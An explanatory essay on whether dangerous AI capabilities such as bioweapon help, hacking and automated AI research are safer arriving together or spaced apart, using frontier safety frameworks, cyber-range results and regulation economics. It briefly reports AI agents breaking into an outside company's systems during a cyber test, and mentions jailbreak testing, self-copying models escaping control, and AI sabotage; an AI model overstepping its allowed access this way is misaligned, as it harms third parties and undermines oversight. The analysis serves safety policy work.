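# Should dangerous AI capabilities arrive together or spaced apart?

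## What it means for capabilities to arrive together or apart

A *dangerous capability* is something an AI system can do that could cause large-scale harm, either because a person misuses it or because the system acts on its own. For example, a model that explains virology to a student could also help a terrorist, and a model that repairs faulty software can also find the flaws an intruder needs. Advanced AI systems have a growing number of these capabilities, and several are developing at the same time, often in the same models. This raises the question of whether people are safer if they arrive close together or spaced apart.

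### The capabilities and their thresholds

The companies that build the most advanced AI models largely agree on which capabilities to worry about. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve developers' policies. The most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research, meaning AI that speeds up the building of better AI. Some companies also watch for models that could act outside human control, for instance by copying themselves between servers and earning money to keep running.

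A *capability threshold* is a level of a dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three capabilities that the company tracks most closely.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with basic technical training real help in making known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process through connected equipment |
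| Cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher would | The model fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

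OpenAI reserves these thresholds for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model above a High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model above a Critical threshold needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to required safeguards. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, describes the principle behind its framework as an if-then commitment. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then the developer must have certain protections, such as filters that block requests about weapons and security against theft of the model. Anthropic adopted its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months.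 The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with one by November 2025. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to the companies' policies.

In practice, the thresholds are imprecise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, criticises the frameworks for "weak teeth" and notes that some thresholds have no number. Anthropic found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Developers also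 change their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's version history that it split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels in March 2025 and revised the one for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026. Changing a threshold changes the date on which a model crosses it, although the model is the same. So any statement that two capabilities arrived "four months apart" has a margin of error that may be as large as the gap itself.

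### Response time

Whether two capabilities have arrived together depends on both the time between them and how quickly people can protect themselves. *Response time* is how long it takes to get working safeguards in place against a new capability. Arrival is *bundled* when two or more dangerous capabilities cross their thresholds within one response time. It is *spaced* when the next dangerous capability comes only after safeguards against the last one are working.

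Suppose a model that can help make a biological weapon arrives three months before a model that can attack a power grid. If safeguards against either take a year, the arrival is bundled, and people face both dangers for nine months before safeguards against either are ready. If safeguards take a month, the arrival is spaced, because the first safeguards are ready two months before the second model arrives.

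Response times vary a great deal, and OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how short one can be. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had confirmed that level and judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. That is only 25 days, but OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. It is also debatable whether the new safeguards count as "working". In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI relies on further layers of monitoring to catch the requests that Astra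 doesn't refuse.

Other responses take far longer. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to learn whether its models help people with biological work, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. That is only the time needed to measure the danger. Anthropic shortened its response time by installing safeguards as a precaution before it had the result. Legislation is slower still, and Anthropic says government action on AI safety has moved slowly through three years of rapid progress. The same gap between two capabilities can therefore be long enough for a company to add filters but much too short for a parliament to pass a law, so calling capabilities "spaced" means little without specifying whose response the gap is meant to allow.

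### What spacing is not

Spacing is easy to confuse with slowness. People who want a dangerous technology to develop more slowly may want different things, and existing writing on technological risk distinguishes three of them. *Ordering* means that one development comes after another, as when cheap machines for printing DNA come after good systems for screening what people print. *Gradualness* means that a technology advances in many small steps rather than a few large jumps, so that people see the danger coming and can study something close to its final form. *Distance from now* means that the technology comes later, which helps because useful work of all kinds is going on in the meantime.

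Spacing is different from all three, as two imaginary schedules show. Suppose four dangerous capabilities arrive over three years, at months 0, 12, 24 and 36 on the even schedule and at months 0, 2, 34 and 36 on the paired schedule. Both schedules have the same start and end dates, the same average speed and the same average arrival date, month 18. The capabilities can also arrive in the same order on both, and each can approach its threshold just as gradually, so the schedules differ only in the gaps between arrivals. The table gives the number of months during which people face two capabilities at once without finished safeguards against either, if every response begins when the capability arrives.

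| Response time | Even schedule | Paired schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 months | 0 months |
| 6 months | 0 months | 8 months |
| 15 months | 9 months | 26 months |

With a response time of one month, both schedules are fully spaced and the difference between them hardly matters. At six months the even schedule is still spaced, while the paired one has become two bundles. At fifteen months neither schedule is spaced, though the paired one has far more overlap. The total time without protection is the same on both schedules in every row, since each of the four capabilities goes unprotected for exactly one response time. Bunching the arrivals only makes the unprotected periods coincide. (The sums assume that people with two problems work as fast on each as people with one, which may well be false.)

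Gradualness is the concept closest to spacing, but it describes how a single capability develops, whereas spacing describes when several capabilities arrive relative to one another. A model could improve at biology and at hacking by tiny steps for two years and then cross both danger thresholds in the same week, which would be gradual but bundled. Arrival would be sudden but spaced if one capability went from harmless to dangerous overnight and no other became dangerous for two years. Spacing also overlaps with ordering, because a spaced arrival by definition puts the safeguards against one danger in place before the next danger arrives. However, it does not determine which danger comes first or ensure that the safeguards against a danger arrive before that danger does.

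Halving the speed of all progress also doubles every gap between capabilities. If the response time is five months, two capabilities three months apart are bundled at full speed, but at half speed they are six months apart and therefore spaced. A pause in all training, by contrast, widens only the gap between the last capability to arrive before it and the first to arrive after it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to part of the training of the company's latest models while it secured its research systems. If a similar halt covered all training everywhere, every later capability would arrive two weeks later, but the gaps between those capabilities would stay the same.

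### Three moments of arrival

A capability arrives in stages. It first exists inside a laboratory, then the public can use it, and later anyone can run it from downloadable *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Models whose weights are free to download are called open-weight, and models that stay on the developer's computers are called closed.

Astra moved quickly from the laboratory to the public. OpenAI announced its suspicion on 7 August and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on 3 September, though it at first planned to limit the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers. Comparable models with downloadable weights usually take longer to appear. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, puts them six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability as of October 2026. If that lag held for Astra, anyone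 could download something comparable in the spring of 2027. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the lag "preparation time", because defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities spread without the same safeguards. AISI treats the risk of misuse as irreversible once weights are released, since nobody can recall them.

The most important of these moments depends on the danger. Automated AI research has its effect inside the laboratory, even if the public never sees the model. A model that exceeds its instructions can also do harm without being released. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, during a cyber test. Strangers who want help with a weapon have to wait for public access, or for the weights if the developer's filters would stop them. OpenAI's two thresholds roughly follow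 this division, since a High capability calls for most of its safeguards by release and a Critical one calls for them during development.

Two capabilities can therefore be spaced by one measure and bundled by another. Suppose a company's models become dangerous in biology in January and in hacking in October, and the company releases nothing until November, when a single model with both abilities is ready. If safeguards take six months to build, the capabilities were spaced for the company's staff, who had time to prepare for the first before the second appeared, but bundled for everyone else. Conversely, one training run may produce both abilities at once, and the developer may open one to the public while limiting the other to approved users for a year. If a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model during that year, anyone with enough computing power gets both together.

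Differences in how long capabilities take to reach open-weight models may widen or narrow the gap between them. Epoch AI finds that in general capability, as opposed to cyber, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. If biological capability spread at that general rate, a biological and a cyber capability that appeared in closed models on the same day would reach open-weight models two or three months apart. Biology may not follow the general rate, but there is no reason to expect every capability to spread at the same speed, so the timing of capabilities inside laboratories may be a poor guide to when the rest of the world will face them.

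### When the gap changes the risk

It is tempting to assume that two dangers at once must be worse than two dangers in turn. Simple probability gives no support to this. Suppose that one capability brings a one-off 10% risk of catastrophe and another a one-off 20% risk, and that the two are independent, so that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the other. The chance of avoiding both is

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72%.

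On these assumptions, the paired schedule is exactly as safe as the even one, because the result doesn't depend on whether the two risks fall in the same week or a century apart. Their order doesn't matter either, since 0.8 × 0.9 gives the same answer. The result holds even if the first catastrophe would leave nobody to face the second, because avoiding both still means getting through each.

Spacing therefore matters only if it breaks one of the assumptions. It might change the size of a risk. If people learn enough from the first danger to halve the second risk, from 20% to 10%, the chance of avoiding both disasters rises to 81%. If they grow complacent during the gap, that chance falls. Spacing might also change whether the risks are linked, as they are when a single fault in a shared safeguard would allow both disasters.

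Finally, spacing can also change how long people are exposed to risk, because many risks continue until the danger is solved. Suppose a longer schedule exposes people to a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe for five extra years. Their chance of getting through those years is about 90%, which lowers the 72% to about 65%. A longer gap can therefore do harm as well as good, and anyone who argues for or against one has to say which of these effects they expect and how large.

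### The two main arguments

The argument for bundling is that much of what protects people against a dangerous AI system has a *set-up cost*, the one-off money and effort needed to create a safeguard, test or institution, however many hazards it then covers. OpenAI's framework requires the same High standard of security for all three of its tracked capabilities, so a company that has secured its model's weights because of biological risks has already done much of the work for hacking. A law that makes developers publish a framework does not need to be passed again for each new danger. If the capabilities arrive together, people can build these shared protections once, at full strength, while their attention is on the problem, and they spend less time only partly protected. The argument depends on *transfer*, which is how far a safeguard or lesson from one hazard also works against another,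 and transfer is never complete. For example, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against a misbehaving model inside the company for High cyber capability but not for High biological capability. The argument also assumes that people can finish the shared protections before several dangers require them at once.

The argument for spacing dangerous capabilities apart is that people rarely get their protection right at the first attempt, and a gap gives them time to study the first danger, repair what failed and prepare better for the next. There may be a *warning shot*, an incident short of catastrophe that raises concern about worse to come and persuades governments to act when forecasts did not. Anthropic's original framework also relied on learning between stages. The company defined the safeguards for its nearer thresholds in detail and deliberately left the later ones mostly blank, hoping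 to fill them in once it better understood what more capable models would be like. That plan works only if there is time between the levels, people use that time, and what they learn from the early danger applies to the later one. The first failure must also not cause *unrecoverable harm*, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control, because people could not learn from it.

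## Whether AI's dangerous capabilities have come together so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their models to put dates on four threshold crossings since the spring of 2025. The table dates each crossing by the release of the first model the company treated as if it had crossed the threshold.

| Date | Company and model | Rating | What the rating means | Time since the company's last crossing |
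|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards | The model may help individuals or small groups get chemical or biological weapons | (first) |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High, biological and chemical | The model may give people with basic training real help in making known threats | (first) |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | The model may automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of flaws | About 7 months |
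| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | The model can find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step | About 7 months |

Anthropic calls its tiers of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), ASL-3 includes programs that screen conversations in real time, manual vetting of users exempt from this screening, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and controls against theft of the model's weights. ASL-3 addresses much the same threat as OpenAI's High rating in biology, so the two companies, using different tests, reached roughly the same point within two months of each other.

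The first three ratings are precautionary, because the companies had no proof that the models were that dangerous but could no longer rule it out. By June 2025, OpenAI expected its models to reach the biology threshold and was already adding safeguards.

The seven months between biology and hacking at OpenAI is the only gap in the table that separates two different dangerous capabilities at the same company. The later gap separates two levels of hacking. For OpenAI, the two capabilities arrived spaced apart, provided that its biology safeguards worked, because those were in place when it released ChatGPT agent. But the capabilities arrived together for most legislatures. Open-weight models tightened the schedule further. If they trail closed models by six to seven months in hacking, as Epoch AI estimates, a downloadable model that matched GPT-5.3-Codex at hacking was due in August or September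 2026, just as Astra reached the Critical level.

The table has no row for automated AI research. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking but judged that it fell short of High for self-improvement, and the company's overview of the Astra release reports no crossing of the self-improvement threshold either. Anthropic's threshold is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In February 2026, Anthropic thought its best model was far from able to fully automate AI research, and it called the risk very low. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview placed that stronger model below the threshold too, but Anthropic was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, and the conclusion depended on Anthropic's judgment that the extra gains did not come from AI speeding up the research.

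### Why one system might gain many abilities at once

In *pretraining*, the first of two main stages of training, a language model learns to predict all kinds of text, including virology papers, reports of software flaws and machine-learning code. As it gets better at prediction, it gets a better grasp of all these subjects, whether or not anyone wanted it to learn them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the field's many methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

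The second stage, *reinforcement learning*, gives the model tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Developers can aim it at particular skills, but some of those skills are useful almost everywhere. An agent that has learned to plan, use software tools and recover from its mistakes over many hours can apply those skills to a computer intrusion as well as to a machine-learning experiment.

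Astra is an example of this breadth. OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzles), and 100% on ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws). However, scores this close to the maximum reveal little about timing, because they would look the same even if one of these abilities had become strong enough to cause concern several months before another.

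### How far abilities move together

Researchers can measure how closely abilities move together by applying principal component analysis to many models' scores on many tests. The method finds the weighted average of the tests that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied it to dozens of publicly available models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). One component accounted for about 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. David Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023) used factor analysis, a related method from human intelligence testing, on 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance.

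Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on more recent models. Besides general ability, it found a second component that distinguished Anthropic's models, which were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics.

A general score can also help forecast specific capabilities. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting how well models perform as agents, some of which use a single measure of overall ability. They then used one such measure, a rating based on people's preferences between models' answers, to forecast scores in software engineering, hacking and AI research. If one measure can forecast all three, the dangerous capabilities among them should rise at roughly the same time.

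A share of 80% still leaves more room for gaps than it seems to. Variance is a squared quantity, so if general ability accounts for 80% of it and everything else for 20%, the typical deviation of one ability from a model's general level is

√(0.2 / 0.8) = 0.5,

or half the typical difference in general level between models. Suppose the models in a sample typically differ in general level by a year's worth of progress. A particular ability would then typically run six months ahead of the general level or six months behind it. Two abilities could easily cross comparable thresholds seven months apart, as biology and hacking did at OpenAI, even though a single factor explained most of the scores.

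The 80% figure is probably also too high for the most advanced models. The samples mix tiny models with large ones, which inflates the share of the variation that the common factor explains, just as testing infants alongside adults would make one factor seem to explain nearly all differences in human ability. The leading models are much closer in general ability, so their individual strengths and weaknesses account for more of the difference between them. The tests in these studies were also mostly written questions, which may be a poor measure of whether a model can run a laboratory protocol or break into a network.

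Even within a single dangerous capability, such as hacking, skills can improve at different rates. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average success rate in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from Sol's 85%, but in evasion, which an intruder also needs, it scored 52% against Sol's 51%.

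The gaps between dangerous capabilities may depend partly on which skills developers reward in training. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on several measures around the time companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, but not on WeirdML, a test in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on that kind of setting. Coding and hacking are easier to reward than laboratory work because a computer can immediately check whether a program runs or an attack succeeds.

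In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compares "Model 2", an unreleased internal Anthropic model, with the earlier Mythos 5. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Tracking only the general index would have missed most of the change in the ability closest to automated AI research.

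### How gaps shrink when progress speeds up

Even if all abilities improved at the same rate, they would become dangerous at different times, because some dangers require more ability than others. Suppose that a single number measures general ability, and that a model becomes dangerous in biology at 100 points, in hacking at 110 and in AI research at 120. The time between crossing two thresholds is the distance between them divided by the speed of progress. If models gain one point a month, they cross each threshold 10 months after the last. If they gain seven points a month, the gap is about six weeks.

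If the speed changed partway through, the early gaps would be a poor guide to the later ones. The table assumes one point a month for the first ten months and different possible speeds after that.

| Speed after month 10 | Biology | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a month | Month 0 | Month 10 | Month 20 |
| 2 points a month | Month 0 | Month 10 | Month 15 |
| 7 points a month | Month 0 | Month 10 | Month 11.4 |

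If safeguards take three months, every arrival is spaced except the last one in the bottom row. If they take six months, hacking and AI research are also bundled in the middle row, where progress has only doubled. People who planned around the first gap would expect another ten months, but they would get five months in the middle row and six weeks in the bottom row.

Progress also comes in jumps, because models are released at intervals. With gains of seven points a month and a new model every three months, each model would be 21 points above the last, enough to cross two of these thresholds at once.

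The sevenfold speed-up in this example matches a recent METR estimate of how much faster *pretraining loss* is falling. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss, expressed as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

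That figure should not go straight into the table, because loss is not the same as capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. For example, Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On the imaginary scale above, a 22-point difference would cross at least two thresholds without any fall in loss.

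OpenAI's record supports the same point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI crossed its High threshold for biology in the middle of that period. Even when loss does fall, nobody has a reliable way to use the fall to predict when a dangerous capability will arrive. The same fall might improve one skill a little and another a lot.

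The break in the trend may also be temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the steep line shows a company catching up, and it should flatten when the backlog runs out. Even so, dangerous capabilities might not arrive spaced apart, because a backlog applied all at once can carry a model past several thresholds together.

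Broader measures of capability suggest a speed-up closer to twofold:

- Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before.
- METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length used to double every seven months, but on more recent models it doubles about every three and a half.
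- In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, its pseudonymous author finds that Anthropic's models also sped up about twofold, but only in late 2025. The author treats this as the same change reaching a second company, so the two speed-ups should not be multiplied into a fourfold one.

Two capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that the measures disagree because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from the Swedish news site Techkoll. For now, the middle row of the table is therefore better supported than the bottom one. That would mean a gap of ten months at the old speed has shrunk to about five.

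### The pace within one capability

AISI's hacking tests show how quickly a single dangerous capability can advance. The institute builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. A full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack in The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In AISI tests a month later, a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah,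 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and AISI did not plant a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both Astra models had broken in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two and a half months later, succeeded in 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168.

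In under eight months, models went from sometimes breaking into a poorly protected network to always breaking into a well-protected one. These results don't give a rate of progress, because AISI changed the test along the way. They also overstate what an ordinary attacker could do, because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

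Testers also need time to build harder tests. AISI and its partners spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to go unsolved for much longer. About seven months separated OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for cyber. If a tester had started work on a harder range when the first threshold was reached, and had also taken five months, they would have had about two months to use it before the second was reached.

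### How much of the spacing comes from the thresholds

The dates in the table of crossings depend on which capabilities a company gives a threshold. Anthropic's record shows fewer crossings than OpenAI's largely because it counts fewer capabilities. Its risk report covers four categories: sabotage by AI models, automated research, and the production of known and of new chemical or biological weapons. It does not cover hacking. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic restricted the model's release, but its policy did not require this, and it recorded no crossing. Anthropic staff were using an early version by 24 February 2026, so under OpenAI's definition of High, Anthropic would probably have crossed a cyber threshold within weeks of OpenAI, about nine months after it adopted its ASL-3 safeguards.

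The height of each threshold matters as much. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can help a person, but reaches the High threshold for cyber only if it can automate the work. If OpenAI had also set the cyber threshold at real help for people with basic training, a model would probably have crossed it well before February 2026, perhaps even before the biology one. If it had required automation in both, hacking would have come first, because automating the production of a biological weapon belongs to the Critical level, which OpenAI's overview of Astra does not report for biology. So the seven-month gap, and even the order of the two capabilities, could result from how OpenAI worded its framework. On the imaginary scale, lowering the hacking threshold from 110 to 100 would put both crossings in the same month.

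OpenAI did write its current definitions before it applied any of these ratings, so it did not choose them to space the ratings out. Its thresholds may also reflect real differences in danger. A novice with a biological weapon could kill far more people than a novice with a computer virus, which is a good reason to worry about biology at a lower level of ability. If the thresholds mark where serious harm begins, the gap between them matters for protection, even though the underlying abilities rose together.

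Testing can also create a gap where none exists. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model danger as a single scale on which testers can see only the highest level that their tests have detected. That level can never be above the true one, so testers tend to notice a crossing late. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that testers have noticed it is

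1 − e^(−kd),

where *d* is how far the model has passed the threshold and *k* is the sensitivity of the tests. Suppose a model is 10 points past its thresholds for both biology and hacking, and that *k* is 0.3 per point for the biology tests but 0.1 for the hacking tests. Testers will have noticed the biology crossing with a probability of 95% and the hacking crossing with a probability of only 63%. The two capabilities may have arrived on the same day, but the published dates could easily be months apart.

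All of these problems apply to automated AI research, where the next crossing may come. On Anthropic's test of whether models can substitute for its researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. All three would cross a threshold of 50%, only Model 2 would cross one of 60%, and none would cross one of 70%. Anthropic's actual threshold concerns the pace of progress, which is harder to measure than a test score, and the company had reworded it by its August 2026 report. Mowshowitz expects companies to modify a threshold, or find another way around it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. If they do, the official date for automated AI research could be well after the capability arrives, which would make the gap between hacking and automated AI research look longer than it was.

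## The case for bundling: paying set-up costs once

The argument for bundling has three premises:

1. Safeguards, tests and institutions have large set-up costs.
2. Much of what people build against one hazard also works against others.
3. People build a protection once the hazards they face are together serious enough to justify its set-up cost.

If all three premises hold, people get protection sooner when dangerous capabilities arrive together. Three hazards arriving at once might justify a new agency immediately, even if each would be too small to justify one alone. Research on ordinary regulation supports the first premise well. The second is partly true of AI, and the third favours bundling only when hazards fall within a certain range of severity.

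### When a rule is worth its fixed cost

The economists Mulligan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, built a model of why some places regulate more than others. In their model, a new rule has a fixed cost, because someone has to draft it, win agreement for it and often staff an office to run it, however few people it affects. It also has a running cost for each dispute it helps to settle. If *n* is the number of disputes, *b* the benefit per dispute, *c* the running cost per dispute and *F* the fixed cost, a community adopts the rule when

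*bn* > *F* + *cn*, which is the same as (*b* − *c*)*n* > *F*.

Suppose the fixed cost is 1,000, the benefit per dispute is 5 and the running cost per dispute is 3. Each dispute then brings a net benefit of 2, so the community adopts the rule if it has more than 500 such disputes. If the running cost is at least as high as the benefit, no number of disputes is enough to cover the fixed cost.

Larger populations have more disputes of every kind, so they can justify rules about rarer problems. Lowering the fixed cost should also lead to more rules. In the model, a rule's benefit is its political value, which may be less than its value to society if the people it would protect have little political voice.

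Mulligan and Shleifer tested the prediction about population by measuring the volume of written law in 37 US states. The correlation between the logarithm of a state's population and the logarithm of its volume of law was 0.88. A state with 1% more people tended to have about 0.31% more law (an elasticity of 0.31), so a state with ten times as many people would have about twice as much. Illinois has twice the population of Indiana and 40% more law. For example, Illinois has an act on fitting peepholes in apartment doors, and Mulligan and Shleifer knew of no such law in Indiana. The link with population held after they adjusted for income, land area and the number of lawyers.

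The model predicts a higher elasticity, about 0.5, under a common assumption about how quickly disputes become rarer from one type to the next. Mulligan and Shleifer suggest that the measured elasticity is lower because every state, whatever its size, needs laws on matters such as murder and elections, and because small states can easily copy the laws of large ones. Among the 17 larger states in the sample, the elasticity was 0.46, close to the prediction.

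The history of occupational licensing also suggests that states copied one another. Across 37 occupations, the ten most populous states introduced licences about five years before the ten least populous. The large states averaged 4.6 million people in 1910 and the small ones 0.3 million, too large a gap for the small states to have closed by growing in five years. More likely, the first states to write a rule made it easier for the rest to write theirs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have benefited in the same way when they followed Anthropic in publishing frontier safety frameworks.

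### Whether an institution makes the next rule cheaper

The case for bundling depends on both fixed costs and transfer, which means that an institution built for one purpose lowers the cost of the next. Mulligan and Shleifer argue that this happens, and their main example is France. After the Revolution, the French state set up a hierarchy of officials that reached from the capital down to the villages, and Napoleon then used it to run conscription. Conquest and colonisation spread the French approach to many other countries, but England and its colonies did not develop such an administration early on. If existing officials make new rules cheaper, countries with civil law (the tradition of France and most of continental Europe) should regulate more than countries with English common law.

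Common-law countries regulate less in most respects. In a comparison of 71 countries that adjusts for population, income and political system, they had about half as many procedures for starting a business, and lighter employment laws. They were also less likely to use conscription, but the death penalty was more common in these countries, which Mulligan and Shleifer call puzzling.

This is indirect evidence for transfer. Legal tradition correlates with many other things, including how far people expect the state to solve their problems, so civil-law countries may regulate more because they want to and not because it costs them less. Law and McLaughlin's *Industry Size and Regulation*, which compared industries across US states, gives another reason for doubt. Larger industries faced more state regulation, as the fixed-cost model predicts, but the fixed costs may be specific to each industry.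 A state that has paid to regulate mining might have to pay again, in full, to regulate banking. Large industries may also attract more rules simply because politicians notice them.

### From people to hazards

Mulligan and Shleifer's model is about how many people a rule affects. Extending it to the number of hazards an institution covers is fairly natural. They note that the total stake in a problem can matter more than the size of the population. In 1910, Wyoming ranked 47th of 48 states by population but 29th by number of miners, and states with more miners tended to introduce workers' compensation earlier, although the correlation was weak. Several hazards at once also raise the total stake. But the extension changes one assumption, because every rule in the original model has its own fixed cost, while bundling needs one cost that several hazards share.

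Suppose a testing institute costs 100 to set up, and protection against each of three hazards is worth 40 after running costs. Protection against two hazards is worth only 80, so the institute is not justified until there are three, when protection is worth 120. If all three arrive together, people build the institute at once and come out 20 ahead. If they arrive two years apart, and people count only the hazards they already face, nobody builds it until the third arrives. By then people have faced the first hazard without protection for four years and the second for two.

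Now suppose protection against each hazard is worth 150. People then build the institute when the first hazard arrives and reuse it for the other two. They pay 100 whether the hazards arrive together or spaced apart, so bundling saves nothing.

| Value of protection against each hazard | All three arrive together | Two years apart, without foresight | Two years apart, with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
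| 40 | Institute built at once | Built in year 4 | Built at once |
| 150 | Built at once | Built at once | Built at once |

Foresight removes the delay in the first row because people can count hazards before they arrive, but they have to be fairly sure the hazards will come. If each of the two later hazards has a probability *p* of arriving, the institute is worth 40 + 80*p* at the start, which exceeds 100 only if *p* is above 75%. People must also be patient. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the institute is worth barely more than 100 at the start, even if all three hazards are certain and arrive two years apart.

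The saving also depends on nearly all of the shared institute's work applying to every hazard. If each hazard also needs special work costing 10, handling it is worth only 30, and handling all three is worth 90. The institute is then not worth building even if all three arrive on the same day.

So bundling brings protection forward only if the hazards are too small to justify it separately, large enough to justify it together, similar enough to share it, and hard to foresee. Each of AI's dangerous capabilities is probably large enough to justify protection on its own, at least for society as a whole. OpenAI reserves its thresholds for harms such as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A safeguard that cuts the chance of a $200 billion disaster by one percentage point is worth $2 billion, which would pay for a lot of testing and filtering.

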